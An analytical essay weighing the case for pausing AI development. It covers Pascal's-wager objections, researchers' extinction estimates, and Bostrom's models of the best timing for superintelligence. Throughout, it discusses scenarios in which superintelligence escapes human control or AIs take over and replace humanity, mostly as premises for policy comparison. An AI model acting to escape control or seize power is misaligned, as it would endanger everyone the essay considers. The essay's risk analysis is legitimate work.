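People in the dispute over pausing AI development disagree about whether the probabilities involved are tiny, and therefore about whether special rules for tiny probabilities matter. Supporters of a pause want governments to stop companies from building more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe. They fear that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, could escape human control and kill everyone. Opponents answer that superintelligence could also cure diseases and prevent other disasters, and that a pause would delay these benefits. Each side accuses the other of ignoring the consequences that count against its position.

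### Is the case for caution a Pascal's wager?

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, imagines someone who says he is a stranded alien, asks for $20 to repair his spaceship, and promises to return with a bazillion dollars' worth of resources. Cohen would keep the $20, partly so that he could still help if a real alien turned up later. He sees a similar mistake in the claims that AI will inevitably bring armageddon and that all work on AI hastens it. He calls these claims speculation and finds it just as plausible that AI will bring utopia, in which case we should hurry, or that safety-minded research will put off armageddon for centuries.

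Cohen's argument repeats the many-muggers reply, but he gives no evidence that the opposite possibilities are equally likely. The view he attacks also doesn't fit Pascal's mugging, because someone who thinks armageddon is inevitable isn't relying on a small probability.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow compares the case for AI precautions to Pascal's wager, after a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that the world has spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a machine god, and that its builders can always ask for more.

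That is a fair question for investors, but it is a weaker objection to Bengio, who was arguing for precautions. He and Doctorow really disagree about probability, since Doctorow doesn't think current methods will lead to intelligence. Five months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that within a year the leading systems had made huge advances in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research itself, which makes it harder to treat the danger as remote.

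The usual reply to the comparison is that the probabilities aren't tiny. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blogger describes asking AI safety workers, for a magazine article, how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and nobody said one in a sextillion. The blogger's own guess is about 1 per cent, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

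Evan Hubinger leads research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. According to MyJoyOnline, he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about models that can improve themselves. Axios also cites an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

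These figures are personal judgements, and they may be too high because people who already fear AI are more likely to work on its safety. But even if 10 per cent were ten times too high, the risk would still be 1 per cent, and insuring a house against a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire is not usually considered a case of Pascal's mugging.

A commenter on the blog post offers a better version of the charge. Even if the risk is large, one person can usually change it only slightly, so choosing a career in AI safety might still be a Pascal's mugging. That choice is closer to voting, where each person has a small share in a large effort. A government that could impose a pause has much more influence. Whether its case is Pascal-style depends on how much the pause would lower the risk, and estimating the size of the risk is not enough to determine that.

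### What each side says the other leaves out

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget what happens if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure their diseases, restore the old to youthful health, help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He instead compares building it to operating on a heart patient who might die during surgery but will die without it.

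He also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Research might move to secret programmes or less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could shift it from civilian companies to armies. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so that the benefits of AI never arrived.

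One supporter of a pause replies that many of these describe a failed pause. A successful one would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and would end only when governments agreed to lift it. This supporter argues that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material, which the world has managed to control without global totalitarianism. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause is impossible. But a government can only attempt a pause, so it should weigh both the chance that the attempt fails and makes things worse and the chance that carrying on goes badly.

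Supporters of a pause say their opponents overlook the difference between a delay and a permanent loss. A cure that arrives ten years late still benefits later generations, who would never exist if everyone died. They add that extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

People who die during a pause, however, would never receive the benefits of superintelligence. At the current death rate, a one-year pause would see about 62 million deaths, though even a successful superintelligence would not prevent all of them. Both sides therefore raise a real concern, and how much weight each concern deserves depends largely on whose lives count.

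### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom's argument for patience, the best known, starts from an apparently overwhelming reason to hurry. In 2003 he estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at a time, and that each second's delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. He called this loss *astronomical waste*.

But galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the future will last a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. A delay of d years then loses d / 1 billion of the total. If the delay also lowers the chance of losing the whole future by Δ, it is worthwhile, roughly, when

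d < Δ × 1 billion years.

Bostrom estimated that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. He concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

By Bostrom's formula, a five-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than five in a billion, so the argument for pausing can rest on a tiny probability, as in Pascal's mugging. One opponent of pausing says that a five-year delay would not be worth it for a reduction of 0.001 of a percentage point, although the formula would allow a 10,000-year delay for that reduction. The opponent compares such reasoning to a mugging but would seriously consider a pause that cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Two people replied that they expect a five-year pause to achieve about that much. Their dispute is then about the evidence for how much a pause would reduce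 the risk, and has little to do with tiny probabilities.

The formula also applies if a pause raises the risk. An increase of five in a billion, perhaps from driving research into military programmes, would outweigh everything the pause did for people alive today. Supporters therefore have to argue that a pause would lower the risk on balance, not just that it would give safety researchers more time.

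Other dangers continue during a pause. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs them against the risk from AI. In a model of this kind, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the AI risk by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that year. Suppose that chance is 0.3 per cent, superintelligence would remove it, and safety research eliminates a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Humanity should then stop waiting once the AI risk falls to about 3 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

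### A calculation in favour of waiting until 2100

A supporter of the PauseAI movement has published a calculation that compares building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100. The values are in dollars, measured against a future in which AI never surpasses human intelligence:

| | By 2034 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ − 10²⁴ |
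| Value if it goes badly | −10¹⁸ | −10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | 5 × 10²⁵ | about 7 × 10²⁵ |

The figure of 10²⁴ represents the harm from 66 more years of disease, ageing and other suffering. That harm is enormous but only 1 per cent of the value of a good future. The PauseAI supporter therefore claims that no reasonable choice of numbers would make pausing wrong.

With these dollar values, waiting is better if it raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to just over 50.5 per cent, a modest requirement for 66 years of research. But the calculation assumes this improvement without deriving it, and doesn't separately account for a pause that backfires. If a pause led to a secret arms race and the chance of success fell to 45 per cent, waiting would be worse. A commenter also objected that the baseline assumes civilization will survive without superintelligence.

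The 1 per cent penalty for delay is reasonable only if future generations count. Most people alive today will be dead by 2100, so the delay would deprive them of nearly all the benefit.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when

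(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That comparison allows only two choices, to launch now or never. In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, but one person in 40 dies each year they wait. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. The second column, which follows from Bostrom's formula, gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

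| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 19 per cent and each year of research cuts it by a tenth, another year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss are roughly equal.

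Under these assumptions, launching without waiting gives people more expected years of life, even using the PauseAI supporter's own probabilities. Launching with a 50 per cent chance of success gives each person an expected 700 years. After a 66-year wait, only about 19 per cent of today's population would still be alive, so even with a 70 per cent chance of success, the expected total is about 220 years each.

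Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, caution is worth more because a very long life is worth less. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. It falls back to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, because they can then test the system itself. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20 per cent. It falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best plan in this scenario is to wait 1.3 years before deploying the system widely. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His paper is therefore a case for a short, late pause,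 though he says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

He prefers that the leading developer pause on its own, because this needs no new enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between competitors. Such an agreement would bring back some of the dangers he lists.

### What the model leaves out

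In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objects that existing people care not only about their own life expectancy but also about their children's happiness and humanity's continuation. A second critic argues that the same analysis would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom tells the first critic that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, though it may be part of a better one. He adds that people also love their parents, and that parents have more to gain from an early launch than children do.

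The reply about parents is fair, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. That wish counts against taking any risk of extinction, and the model gives it no weight. A third commenter doubts that the wish is very strong, citing falling birth rates and rising emissions. But people can want humanity to survive without wanting more children themselves.

Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Olle Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He rejects the gamble even though he has a strong personal interest in medical progress.

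The result also depends on how soon medicine would improve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years. As one reader complained, he never estimates how likely this is. This is a serious gap, because AI well short of superintelligence might produce such a breakthrough.

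### If AIs inherited the future

Supporters of delay usually treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future. One critic objects that AIs that replaced humanity could still settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave no civilization behind. If the AIs' lives were as valuable as human ones, most of the future value counted in the astronomical waste argument would survive. The critic concludes that the standard case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which utilitarians have no reason to share because they should care about well-being whoever has it.

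Commenters replied that nobody has shown that an AI civilization would be comparable in value to ours, since AIs might not be conscious or might not care about anything that makes a life good. The critic answered that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because such a civilization could be worth far more or far less than ours.

This appeal to symmetry leaves out a relevant difference. We know that humans are conscious and that many of them care about others, but we don't know whether either will be true of future AIs. That favours human control, though the critic is right that supporters of delay rarely defend the premise that human control is better.

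The premise changes Bostrom's formula. If an AI-run future is worth a fraction v of a human-run one, lowering the chance of a takeover by Δ gains only about Δ × (1 − v). If v is 0.9, a one-percentage-point reduction in that chance is worth a million years of delay instead of 10 million, which is still far longer than any proposed pause. If v is 1, the distant future gives no reason to wait, and the decision depends on how it affects people alive today.

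Supporters of a pause don't have to be utilitarians, though. They can think it's wrong to gamble with billions of lives, or want humanity to continue. Even the critic agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed.

### How much safer would a pause have to make AI?

The table compares these positions by how far a five-year pause would have to lower the risk, from an assumed 20 per cent, to be worthwhile. The first row uses Bostrom's model for existing people, without discounting. The other rows assume a future of a billion years, and some include a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that civilization ends in another catastrophe, which superintelligence would prevent.

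| Whose lives count | Value of an AI-run future | Yearly chance of another catastrophe | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | Not counted | Not counted separately | 10 percentage points |
| Future generations too | 90% of a human-run one | 0.1% | 5 percentage points |
| Future generations too | Nothing | 0.1% | 0.4 of a point |
| Future generations too | 90% of a human-run one | None | 5 in 100 million |
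| Future generations too | Nothing | None | 4 in a billion |

Someone who expects a five-year pause to cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent should support it on every row. If they expect a cut of only 1 percentage point, they should oppose it on the first two rows and support it on the other three. A cut of 0.001 of a percentage point would justify a pause only on the last two rows, which leave out every other catastrophe.

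Nobody has measured how much risk a year's pause would remove. Axios quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. That is a reason to want more time, but it also makes it hard to know what researchers would achieve during a pause.

The timing of the pause could matter more than its length. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year before a sufficiently capable system exists. At that rate, a five-year pause now would lower a 20 per cent risk by only about 4.5 percentage points. The late pause of 1.3 years would lower it by nearly 10 points, because researchers could study the finished system. These rates are assumptions, but they support the best argument against pausing now, which is that a shorter pause later would save more lives.

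The best reply is that the later pause may never happen. Developers would have to hold back a finished, extremely valuable system while rivals were only months behind, and keep it under control while they tested it. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. If a late pause has only a one-in-three chance of happening, it reduces risk by about 3 points in expectation, less than the 4.5 from pausing for five years now.
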